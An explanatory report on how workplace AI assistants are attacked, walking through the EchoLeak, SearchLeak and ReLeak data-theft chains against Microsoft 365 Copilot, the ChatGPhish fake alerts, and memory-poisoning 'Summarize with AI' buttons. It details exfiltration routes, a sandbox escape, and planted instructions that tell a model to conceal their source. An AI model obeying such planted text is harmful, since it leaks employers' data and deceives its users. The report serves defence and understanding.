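# Security of AI assistants that read, approve and sign in at work

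## What changes when an AI assistant becomes part of the work itself?

An embedded assistant is an AI assistant that a software maker has built into workplace tools, such as email, shared documents, code review and web browsers. It can read what those tools contain and act in them, for example by sending a message, changing a file or making a payment. Its core is a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, like the one behind ChatGPT. Ordinary software around the model fetches material for it to read and carries out the actions it proposes.

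The security of these assistants depends largely on what outsiders can make them do. Someone without an account at a company can still email its staff, fill in a form or publish a web page. If an assistant inside the company reads that text, the person who wrote it may be able to steer a program that works with an employee's permissions. Researchers have shown many times that this can succeed. Many of them work for firms that sell protection against it, so it matters whether attackers have used a given flaw against real victims or researchers have only demonstrated it.

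### From the chat window to the inbox

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, a user who wanted help with an email copied it into a window, read the answer and did everything else by hand. Outside text reached ChatGPT only through the user. A bad answer could mislead someone, but ChatGPT could not forward a contract or make a payment itself.

An assistant built into workplace software fetches much of the text it reads, often from places where other people can write, and its output can take effect without anyone copying it into another program. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft began selling to large companies in November 2023, was an early example, mostly of the change in what an assistant reads. It answers questions and drafts text inside Word, Outlook and Teams, using the mail and files the user can open.

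By the end of April 2026, OpenAI was offering workspace agents, which a team sets up once and then shares. They run in the cloud while their users are away, on a schedule or in response to Slack messages. OpenAI reports that its sales staff use one to combine call notes with research on possible customers and to draft follow-up emails in a salesperson's inbox, and that its accountants use another to prepare the month-end books. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* also lists routing vendor, procurement and approval requests as a use.

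On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, agents that stay on between conversations. Each dot works from its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 other applications (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). A dot without a task looks for ways to be useful, but its connections are then read-only, so it cannot send or change anything. Dots went first to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, while Enterprise customers got a trial version that was off by default (OpenAI, 2026, *ChatGPT release notes*). On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and turned them on by default for Enterprise (OpenAI, 2026, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), and they will soon have their own email addresses, according to Keverenge (2026, *OpenAI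 brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

Since September, users have also been able to have ChatGPT start a task whenever something changes in a connected application, such as when new information arrives in a channel. This means the user no longer has to begin every exchange, as they did in the chat window. If outsiders can post in the channel, they can trigger a task, possibly while the employee is asleep.

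Some specialists are holding back, including Hed Kovetz, a co-founder of the identity-security company Silverfort. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (October 2026), he said that he would love the help but does not trust commercial agents with his email or bank details. He worries that other people could take advantage of the agents, and that the agents could exceed their instructions even without an attacker. The risk from attackers depends on how an assistant gets an employee's powers.

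### Borrowed authority

An assistant reaches a mailbox or file store through a connector, a link that lets it read or act in another service (OpenAI calls its connectors "apps"). To set one up, the employee signs in on the other service's own page and reviews and approves the permissions the assistant requests. The service then issues an access token, a digital pass that lets software use the account without the password. From then on, the assistant can see what the employee can see, within those permissions.

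OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes two precautions. ChatGPT never receives the password, and the surrounding software keeps the token out of the text that the model reads, which makes it much harder for an attacker to extract the token through the model. These precautions protect the token itself but don't control how the assistant uses it. A misled model can still direct the software to search the mailbox or send a message, and the software will present a valid token.

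Security engineers have long called this the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. An archive clerk makes the same mistake by fetching a personnel file for a caller who falsely claims to be from head office. The clerk has a genuine key and the right to use it, but the request came from the wrong person.

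The usual protection is a check at a trust boundary, a point such as a company's mail server where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. An embedded assistant adds more of these boundaries, because every connector that brings in other people's text creates one. It also enlarges the attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider can try to influence a system or take data from it. A contributed article in The Hacker News promoting the security company Reco defines an embedded assistant's attack surface to include every input, output and integration that the model touches. Reco has an interest in a wide definition, but the two incidents in the article support it, and neither required tampering with the model. In one, a pair of browser extensions posing as AI helpers stole chat data from more than 900,000 users. In the other, a researchers' demonstration,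 instructions hidden in a code repository led IBM's coding assistant to run malicious software.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The IBM demonstration was a case of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that an assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) says he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Many people now use it for any trick that makes a chatbot say something embarrassing, which Willison calls jailbreaking. He distinguishes the two because developers who confuse them tend to think prompt injection only embarrasses the model maker and doesn't concern them.

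The comparison with databases partly explains the weakness. A website that looks up customers by name sends its database a command containing the name. If the site pastes in whatever a visitor types, a visitor can alter the command by typing a fragment of database language. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the name separately. The database interprets the command before it handles the name, and it never executes the name.

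A language model has no such second channel. Before a model can work on a request, the software around it joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any fetched emails or documents into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then computes

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Nothing in that expression records who wrote any particular token. Developers do insert markers to show where the user's words begin and where a document begins, and they train models to give the user's words more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and the weight is a habit that the model has learned. A habit can be strong without being a guarantee.

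*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that tells a model to score each CV against the requirements of a job. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, so a piece of data becomes an instruction even though the candidate never had access to the system. David C expects that developers may never be able to rule this out the way parameterised queries rule out SQL injection. The post recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which means designers should assume that it will sometimes obey the wrong person and should limit what can happen when it does. The harm a planted instruction can do depends on which tools the model can use, and in the worst case it equals the harm an attacker could do with those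 tools directly.

The weakness is also hard to measure by testing. Models do not produce the same output every time, as Willison points out, and an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways. An assistant that ignores a planted instruction ten times may follow it, or a reworded version, the next time.

### A supplier meeting and an invoice

An invented example shows where outsiders' words enter ordinary office work. On Tuesday, Maria, who buys timber for a furniture maker, asks her assistant to prepare her for Thursday's meeting with the timber supplier and deal with their invoice. The request is realistic enough. Riley reports that one early tester's dot noticed its owner had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it. OpenAI has also tested specialist agents for procurement and invoice processing on its own staff.

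| Step | Who wrote the input | Whose authority the assistant uses | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Maria wrote the request; the supplier, colleagues and anyone else who emailed her wrote the messages | Maria's, through the mailbox connector | Into the text that the model works from |
| Open the attachment | Whoever sent the invoice, normally the supplier's accounts department | Maria's right to open her own mail | Into the same text |
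| Summarise | Outsiders wrote the emails and the invoice; colleagues wrote the contract and the notes on prices | Maria's right to read company files | To Maria as a briefing, and perhaps into a draft reply to the supplier |
| Ask approval | The assistant, drawing on everything it has read | Maria's own, since she decides | To Maria's screen; her answer goes back to the assistant |
| Sign in | The company's settings, or a link in an email, supply the address of the payment site | Maria's account, or a shared account that the company set up for the assistant | To the payment site, which opens a session |
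| Pay | The author of the invoice supplies the amount and the bank details | The company's, through that session | Money to the bank account on the invoice; a confirmation to the supplier |

Maria wrote one sentence of all this, and outsiders wrote much of the rest. Every step uses her authority or her employer's.

The first crossing happens early, when the assistant searches Maria's mailbox for the supplier's messages. The search returns whatever matches, which may include an email from a stranger who mentions the supplier by name. Maria would probably have skipped that email, but the assistant reads it because it looks relevant, and the stranger's words become part of the model's input.

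A good summary for Maria should include what the supplier wants and the highest price her company will accept, so the assistant opens the internal notes. The supplier's emails and the price ceiling are then in the same text, which the assistant may also use to draft a reply to the supplier.

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse a proposed action, which puts Maria back in the process. By default, OpenAI's workspace agents ask before every action that changes something in a connected application, though the person who built the agent can change this setting. However, the description Maria sees is one the assistant has put together from the emails and attachments in question.

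The payment shows why a designer cannot simply tell the assistant to ignore everything outsiders write. Maria wants the supplier's invoice to determine the amount and the payee. She doesn't want it to determine anything else, such as which files the assistant opens or whom it writes to. People make this distinction without thinking. A clerk who found a request for a copy of last year's contract in an invoice would think it odd and ask someone. People fell for forged invoices long before AI and still do, but they rarely follow unrelated instructions in an invoice.

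### Three conditions for data theft

Suppose the stranger's email contains instructions to the assistant, designed to obtain the price ceiling. If the model follows them, it opens the internal notes, copies the figure and emails it to an outside address. This is exfiltration, the movement of data out of an organisation without permission. The stranger didn't need to crack a password or exploit an error in the mail program, and Maria might have asked for each of the steps herself on another day.

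The theft works only if the assistant has access to private data (the notes), reads content from outsiders (the email), and can send data out (the message). Willison stated this rule in June 2025 and called the combination the "lethal trifecta". Without access to the company's files, the assistant has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only what Maria and her colleagues write, the stranger cannot give it instructions. If it cannot send anything out, the stranger may still spoil Maria's briefing with false statements, but the price ceiling stays inside the company.

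Many of the ways data can leave are easy to overlook because they do not look like sending. Any request to a web server carries text to whoever runs the server. Willison warns that an assistant can therefore pass on stolen data by putting it in the address of an image it loads from an outside server or a link it shows the user to click.

Users can also bring the three conditions together by accident when they add several connectors that are each harmless alone. Sometimes a single connector meets all three conditions. In 2025 researchers found that a connector for GitHub, a service where programmers store and discuss code, could read public comments that anyone can post, open private code and publish proposed changes. An attacker could plant instructions in a comment and collect the private code from the published changes.

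Willison's post lists 17 products and connectors in which this kind of attack had turned up between April 2023 and June 2025. They include ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which researchers had shown they could attack by email only weeks before the post. Most of these cases were reported by researchers, so the list is good evidence that the flaw was common but little evidence of how often criminals used it. The makers fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the data left, but the models would still follow planted instructions. Blocking that route works well for an assistant that only answers questions, but it is much harder for one like Maria's, whose job includes writing to suppliers. Assistants like hers also become more useful with every new place they can read from and write to, so they will tend to meet all three conditions.

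The rule covers data theft, but not every harm that a planted instruction can do. If the stranger sends a convincing invoice with a different account number and the assistant pays it, the company loses money even though no data was stolen. That fraud requires only an outsider's text and the authority to pay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service for agents that hides the user's card details from them and requires the user's approval for purchases. Hiding the card number keeps an attacker from stealing it through the agent, but whether the money goes to the right party still depends on what the user understood when approving the payment.

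## How can reading an email lead an assistant to leak company files?

Maria's assistant found the stranger's email through retrieval, the search that an embedded assistant runs before it answers. The language model's training didn't cover Maria's suppliers or her company's prices, so the software has to look them up for each question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published three reports, EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, on ways to get confidential data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. In EchoLeak and ReLeak, the attack began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. All three attacks were demonstrations, and Microsoft fixed the flaws before the researchers published the details. Nobody has reported a theft from a real victim using any of these methods.

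### How a stranger's email gets in

Suppose Maria asks, "What's the latest on the oak order?" The software searches her mailbox, her chats and the files she can open. Many retrieval systems compare meanings as well as words. They convert every passage of text into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. They convert Maria's question in the same way and then score each passage against it, often with the formula

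similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

where q is the vector for the question and d is the vector for the passage. A score close to 1 means that the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The software takes the passages with the highest scores, places them in one text with Maria's question, and gives that text to the model.

The formula has no term for who wrote a passage or whether Maria has read it. A designer can add other signals, such as the date or the sender, but Maria would want the search to find a relevant message from a new supplier. So an unread email about oak from a stranger can rank alongside the contract and the internal notes on prices.

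The search includes a permission check, which limits the results to items that Maria is allowed to open. This keeps her from reading a colleague's salary review through the assistant. The stranger's email passes the check because she is the recipient, and the check doesn't control whose instructions the assistant follows.

An attacker therefore needs very little. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, assume an outsider who cannot use the company's Copilot and can only send a plain-text email, without malware, that gets past the spam filter. They also assume that the employee sometimes uses Copilot. The attack is called "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, but the victim does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email.

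### EchoLeak and its four obstacles

Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, built a working version of EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) calls the technique an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside an organisation leads a model to use data from inside it. Ravia warns that the technique may work on other assistants that use retrieval.

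Between the attacker's email and the attacker's server stood four obstacles. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct how the email got past each of them.

Microsoft screened the text Copilot read with a classifier, a program that labelled it "probably an injection" or "probably harmless". The classifier could catch a message that openly told Copilot to ignore its previous instructions. Aim's email looked like an ordinary business request to the person who received it, and the classifier let it through. Many genuine emails ask for documents and summaries, so a classifier strict enough to stop every email like Aim's would block many of those too. Aim's email also told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, which hid the source from the employee.

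Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the planted instructions had it write a link to the attacker's server with the confidential text inside the address. To prevent such leaks, Microsoft's software stripped outside links from Copilot's answers. But Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format its answers, lets the address of a link appear either next to the linked words or further down, like a footnote, and the filter recognised only the first form. Microsoft could completely fix this programming oversight, unlike the model's tendency to follow planted instructions.

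A link that survived the filter would have done nothing until the employee clicked it, but browsers load images as soon as they display a page. The instructions had Copilot present the address as the location of an image, so the employee's caution about links offered no protection. At most, the employee saw what looked like a broken image.

Copilot's page used a content security policy, a common safeguard that lists the sites from which the browser can load content. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser would have blocked a direct request to it. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address it received. The browser sent its request to Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server with the confidential text still in the address. The policy applied to the browser's request but not to the one Teams made. The Teams service was itself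 a confused deputy, since it used its approved status on behalf of an attacker who had none.

Microsoft began fixing the flaw in April 2025 and finished the work on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its research on 11 June, and Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. According to The Next Web, EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula for rating the severity of software flaws.

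Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to steal data from an AI system in commercial use. This slightly overstates what happened, because Aim only demonstrated the theft. Willison (2025), in a note on *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, was less surprised and described it as an extended variant of a familiar attack. EchoLeak stood out because it needed no click, started from an ordinary email and worked on a product that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024.

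### SearchLeak and the login codes

The data-security company Varonis published the next of the three reports, *SearchLeak*, a year later, on 15 June 2026. It describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of the product that searches a company's mail and files. The attacker's instructions were part of a link that the victim had to click, rather than text already in the mailbox.

The link opened Copilot's search page with the attacker's request already filled in, because the page treated text in the web address as if the user had typed it. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection. Copilot then searched with the permissions of the person who had clicked, and that search retrieved the confidential material.

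The attack then used two older kinds of web flaw to get the data out. One was a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Copilot's page was meant to remove dangerous content from answers, but the browser could act on that content before the removal had finished. The other was server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets someone else's server to send a request. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, sent the request to the attacker, much as Teams had done in EchoLeak. Security teams have dealt with both kinds of flaw for years, and The Next Web concludes that prompt injection is making old web flaws dangerous again.

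SearchLeak could expose emails, meeting details and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage services. It could also expose the one-time codes that many services email to people who are signing in. These codes protect an account when someone has already stolen its password. With both the password and the code, an attacker could get into accounts unrelated to Copilot.

The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so the victim had little reason to be suspicious. Tools that block suspicious links were also unlikely to flag it, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

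The official severity ratings disagree about how much that click matters. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* traces the gap to a single entry in the formula, which records whether the attack needs the victim to do something. For a flaw like this one, CVSS adds two parts:

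impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U

In the formula, 0.56 represents a serious loss of confidentiality with no damage to the data. The three fixed factors in the second line mean that the attack works over a network, is not complicated and requires no account. U is 0.62 if the victim has to act and 0.85 if not. The totals are 6.43 and 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5 and 7.5. Microsoft's entry matches Varonis's description of the attack, in which the victim had to click. But the formula lowers the score equally whether the victim has to click an obviously dubious link or a real Microsoft address.

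Microsoft published its record of the flaw on 4 June 2026, according to Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the flaw as not exploited and includes a statistical estimate from late June that put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about half a percent.

### Three exits in ReLeak

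The EchoLeak team studied Copilot again in 2026. The team was by then part of Cato Networks, a network-security company that had bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three new zero-click attack chains for stealing data from Copilot.

All three attack chains began as EchoLeak had, with hidden instructions in an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary work question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's injection defences failed to stop any of them. The chains differed in how they sent the data out.

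Copilot put confidential text into the address of an image in its answer. The browser loaded the image automatically, and the request passed through Bing to the attacker's server. SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed a click (Antipov 2026, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, "You don't even have to open the email").

Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint. The planted instructions had it write a link containing confidential text into such a file. Microsoft's servers followed the link when they processed the saved file in the background. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026), citing BleepingComputer, reports that in Cato's tests the requests arrived between one and eight minutes after the chat ended, though nobody had opened the file. A filter that cleans up the answer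 on the employee's screen cannot catch this, because the link is in the file.

Copilot's **code interpreter** writes and runs small Python programs for tasks such as adding up figures in a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can reach. Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but Cato's researchers got around the restriction, and a program then sent confidential data straight to an outside server. Unlike this failure of a security barrier, the other two exits abused functions that were working normally, fetching an image or processing a file.

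Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft fixed them all on its own servers.

| Exit | Catalogue number | Fixed | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 | Critical, 8.6 |
| Link in a generated file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 | No confirmed public score |
| Image through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 | No confirmed public score |

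The code interpreter flaw's score was revised from 7.4 to 8.6. CVSS gives a flaw that exposes confidential data beyond the faulty component 7.4 if the victim has to act and 8.6 if not. The revision may therefore reflect a decision that asking Copilot an ordinary question doesn't count as an action by the victim, though other combinations of CVSS entries can produce the same scores. When Cato published, the public records for two of the three flaws were still empty placeholders.

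Customers can also add the code interpreter to agents they build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio. Antipov found no confirmation that the flaw affected those products.

At publication, Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks, but an employer would have had trouble noticing an attack. In the Bing chain, the company's network traffic would have shown one of its own browsers contacting a Microsoft service. In the file chain, the request to the attacker came from Microsoft's servers and never crossed the company's network. Microsoft is in a much better position than Cato to search for past misuse. It said publicly that it had found none for EchoLeak, but the statement about ReLeak comes from Cato.

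### Trigger, reach and exit compared

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A question that leads Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email | A click on a link to a Microsoft address | A question that leads Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email |
| Reach | Emails and files that the employee can open | Emails, login codes, meeting details, files in SharePoint and OneDrive | Confidential data within the employee's permissions |
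| Exit | Image address, through Teams | Web request, through Bing | Image address through Bing; link in a generated file; code interpreter |
| Known use against real victims | None | None | None |

EchoLeak and ReLeak scored higher than SearchLeak, which makes sense because they don't need the employee to click anything. Training employees not to click on strange links does nothing against an email they never see. However, the attacker has less control, because the email has to match a question the employee happens to ask, and they might ask it an hour later or never.

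SearchLeak ran when the user clicked, using a search request the attacker had written. This made it better suited to stealing a particular item, especially a login code, since these codes usually expire within minutes. For a company whose staff receive such codes by email, SearchLeak could have been the most damaging of the three attacks, even though it had the lowest score.

An attacker who reached an employee's Copilot could steal only what that employee could open, so a finance director's Copilot would expose far more than a new trainee's. Companies often give staff access to more files than they need. For years this mattered less because nobody had time to look through them all, but Copilot can search them in seconds.

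Most of the routes for getting data out depended on one Microsoft service trusting another. The browser's list of approved sites included Teams in EchoLeak and Bing in the later attacks, and Microsoft's own servers followed the link in the file. One insecure service on such a list can let data out, and a company as large as Microsoft runs many services that fetch things from the web.

### Was there too little progress in a year?

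Cato's researchers think Microsoft should have done better. A year after EchoLeak, they wrote that "too little progress has been made." Cato sells protection for workplace AI, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it also knows the product's weaknesses unusually well.

Reddy and Gujral describe Microsoft's classifier, link filter and list of approved sites as separate layers of defense, so if one misses an attack, another may stop it. They report that Microsoft later began removing footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content. Its patches also reportedly included options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in some situations. Microsoft also closed every route for leaking data that the researchers reported.

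Microsoft took three to five months to fix EchoLeak, about four to seven weeks to fix the code interpreter flaw, and about twelve to sixteen weeks to fix the other two ReLeak flaws. Its repairs to the business version of Copilot seem to have become faster, though three reports are limited evidence. Microsoft was slower with the consumer version. Varonis reported a one-click attack called Reprompt in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Another Varonis finding, CoSnitch, went unfixed from December 2025 until 18 August 2026, according to the United Nations University.

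Cato's criticism is most convincing on how an attacker's instructions reach Copilot. In January 2025, a stranger's email could enter the same text as a company's internal files, and Copilot would follow the instructions in it. This was still true in the summer of 2026. Lahav (2026) also found the weakness for the security company Rubrik, showing in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* that a malicious document could give an attacker a live connection to an employee's Copilot session and let them send requests and read the answers.

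However, these reports describe only successful attacks and leave out how many attempts the classifier blocked, so they can't show whether Copilot has become harder to attack. It may well have. Copilot refused some attempts by Cato's researchers, who used AI agents to write test cases, analyse the refusals and adjust the next attempt. If attackers have become more persistent, a better defence could still result in the same number of published flaws. That improvement may not make Microsoft's customers much safer, since criminals can use AI agents too.

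ReLeak did not use the Teams service from EchoLeak, and two of its exits relied on Copilot's ability to create files and run code. A product that can do more has more ways to leak, so more exits don't prove that Microsoft neglected the old ones. But Microsoft chose to add these abilities while Copilot could still mistake a stranger's text for instructions, and it was reasonable to expect attackers to try to use them.

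The repeated use of Bing is harder to excuse, because Microsoft had published its record of SearchLeak by early June 2026, and within about eleven weeks Cato had reported another attack chain that sent data out through Bing. An attack that combines several flaws stops working when the company repairs any one of them, so Microsoft may have corrected the search page and left the route through Bing open.

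On balance, Cato is right that Microsoft had not solved the central problem in a year, but Cato's evidence doesn't show how much harder the attacks had become. Microsoft mostly dealt with known ways to leak data one at a time, which protects customers against the latest reported attack but not the next one.

Reddy and Gujral propose a more basic change, which is to keep outside email separate from internal documents in the text the model reads. Marking the outside text is the weaker way to do this, since a model can ignore the marks. Excluding it altogether would be safer, but then Copilot could not tell someone like Maria what her supplier had written about the oak order.

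## Can people rely on the links, warnings and advice an assistant shows them?

An assistant can also do harm without leaking anything, by repeating an outsider's message to Maria. Suppose a fraudster emails her in the timber supplier's name, claiming that the supplier has changed banks. The assistant then includes the new bank account in her briefing for Thursday's meeting, alongside the delivery date and the price of oak. It has summarized the email accurately. The fraudster didn't need prompt injection, because the email is meant to deceive Maria and contains no instructions for the assistant.

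An outsider who does plant instructions can do more, such as add a link or a security warning that looks like the assistant's own. Either way, the message reaches Maria through a tool she chose and uses every day.

### What a summary leaves out

A summary can drop all the clues that Maria might have noticed if she had opened the email herself. The sender's address differed from the supplier's by one letter. The usual signature might have been missing, or the logo might have looked stretched. Many mail programs also mark messages from outside the company, and resting the pointer on a link would have shown her where it led. The summary also replaces the fraudster's wording, which may have been clumsy, with the same fluent prose the assistant uses for the contract and her colleagues' notes.

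People do seem to judge a message partly by its sender. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 phishing emails written by a language model. (Phishing means impersonating someone to obtain passwords, money or access.) The more credible the sender looked, the less suspicious people found the email (a rank correlation of −0.44, on a scale from −1 to 1). Suspicion also fell as the emails became more personal (−0.49). These correlations don't establish cause. But if people do judge messages this way, Maria is unlikely to be suspicious of a briefing from her own assistant about her own order.

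AI summaries are usually faithful to the original text. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) covers 41,331 summaries of news articles from Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. On average, the original article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary, as rated by a language model. This is fairly reassuring for readers of honest articles, but a faithful summary of a fraudulent email repeats the email's false claims.

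### A fake alert in ChatGPT's answer

*ChatGPhish*, published by the identity-security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, describes how a web page could put an attacker's links and warnings into ChatGPT's answer. The researchers added instructions to the description of a software project on GitHub, then opened the page in Firefox and used a menu item that asks ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT wrote a normal summary of the project, then added a fake security alert about the user's account, including a link the researchers had chosen. They got the same result with an ordinary web page about Kosovo on their own server.

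The model followed instructions in the page, which is a familiar failure. ChatGPT's website then turned the model's output into a live link, with no label to show that the address came from the page. The links and images delivered an attacker's message to the user, unlike the image addresses in EchoLeak, which had sent confidential text out of a company.

Another version displayed a QR code, which Permiso considers more serious. A user who distrusts a link can check its address, company software can block known malicious sites, and a password manager may warn that a login page is on the wrong site. A QR code takes the user from the computer to a phone, where many of these protections are missing. Many phones show the name of the site before opening it, so the user still has some chance to notice that it is the wrong one.

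ChatGPT's page also loaded images from outside servers automatically, which gave the attacker the user's IP address, some browser details and the time of the summary. The attacker could use this information to confirm that a particular person had read a particular page through ChatGPT, and then prepare a more targeted attack.

ChatGPhish was a demonstration. To use it, an attacker would have to plant the instructions on a page, and a victim would have to ask for a summary of that page and then follow the link or scan the code. But many websites let strangers post text, and it is normal to ask for a summary of a long page.

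OpenAI's known response consists of short replies listed in Permiso's report. Permiso first reported the problem on 29 April, and OpenAI answered the next day that it could not reproduce it from the details provided. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which OpenAI classified as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. The duplicate label suggests that OpenAI already knew about the problem, but it doesn't show whether the company planned to fix it. On 31 May, eWeek's *'ChatGPhish' Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) reported that there was no apparent fix.

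Other products have had similar weaknesses. In March 2026 Permiso showed that instructions in an email could alter Microsoft Copilot's summary of it. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw in BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, in which hidden instructions in an article produced a summary that misled users into granting access. The developers have fixed it.

Criminals have already exploited people's trust in ChatGPT without needing prompt injection. *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) describes a campaign, discovered by researchers at the security company Huntress, that targeted people who searched for ChatGPT on Google. The criminals used a feature that lets people publish their own customised chatbots on the ChatGPT site. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) explains that they named their bot "Plus 5.6"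 to make it look like an official OpenAI model. The bot sent users to a fake security check on another site, which tried to get them to run a command that could install malware with access to their files, screen, webcam and microphone. A user who checked the address of the first page would have found that it really was ChatGPT's.

### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember

Ordinary companies also try to influence what assistants tell people. In February, Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in, much like the link in SearchLeak. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

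This can work because many assistants now have a memory that carries facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. An assistant that saves the instruction will treat it as the user's own preference. Microsoft calls the practice "AI recommendation poisoning".

Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. The report's introduction gives slightly different figures of "over 50" prompts and 14 industries. All 31 companies were real businesses rather than criminals, and one was a security vendor. Website owners can add the buttons with ready-made tools, whose makers advertise them as a way to get more mentions in AI answers.

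These were real attempts to influence real users, but Microsoft gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some methods no longer work on Copilot. The report's story of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation is invented. A search of email traffic would miss any button whose address nobody had emailed, so the true number of companies is probably higher than Microsoft's count.

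Businesses have tried to influence search engines for decades, and some of this is the same practice aimed at assistants. But here the instruction is stored among the user's own preferences. Suppose Maria clicked such a button on a timber merchant's blog in spring, and in autumn she asks her assistant to compare oak suppliers. The assistant ranks that merchant first. Its answer may contain no false statement or suspicious link, so she has little reason to notice anything wrong. She could find the cause in her assistant's list of saved memories, which most assistants let users view and edit, but only if she thought to look there.

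Microsoft also points out that many of these sites have comment sections. An assistant that has learned to trust the site may also trust the comments, which anyone could have written.

### How often do people notice?

No controlled study appears to have compared people who read a fraudulent message with people who read an assistant's summary of it. The closest is *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), in which 162 people in the US judged 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. The researchers had planted errors in about 30% of the answers. Each participant could check the answers against one kind of evidence: the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs or an explanation by an AI model. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, whether or not it was right.

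| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers that people accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers that people caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

The last row follows approximately from the two above it. If c is the share of correct answers that people accepted and w is the share of wrong answers that they caught, then

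accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3w

acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − w)

and subtracting one from the other gives

w = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6.

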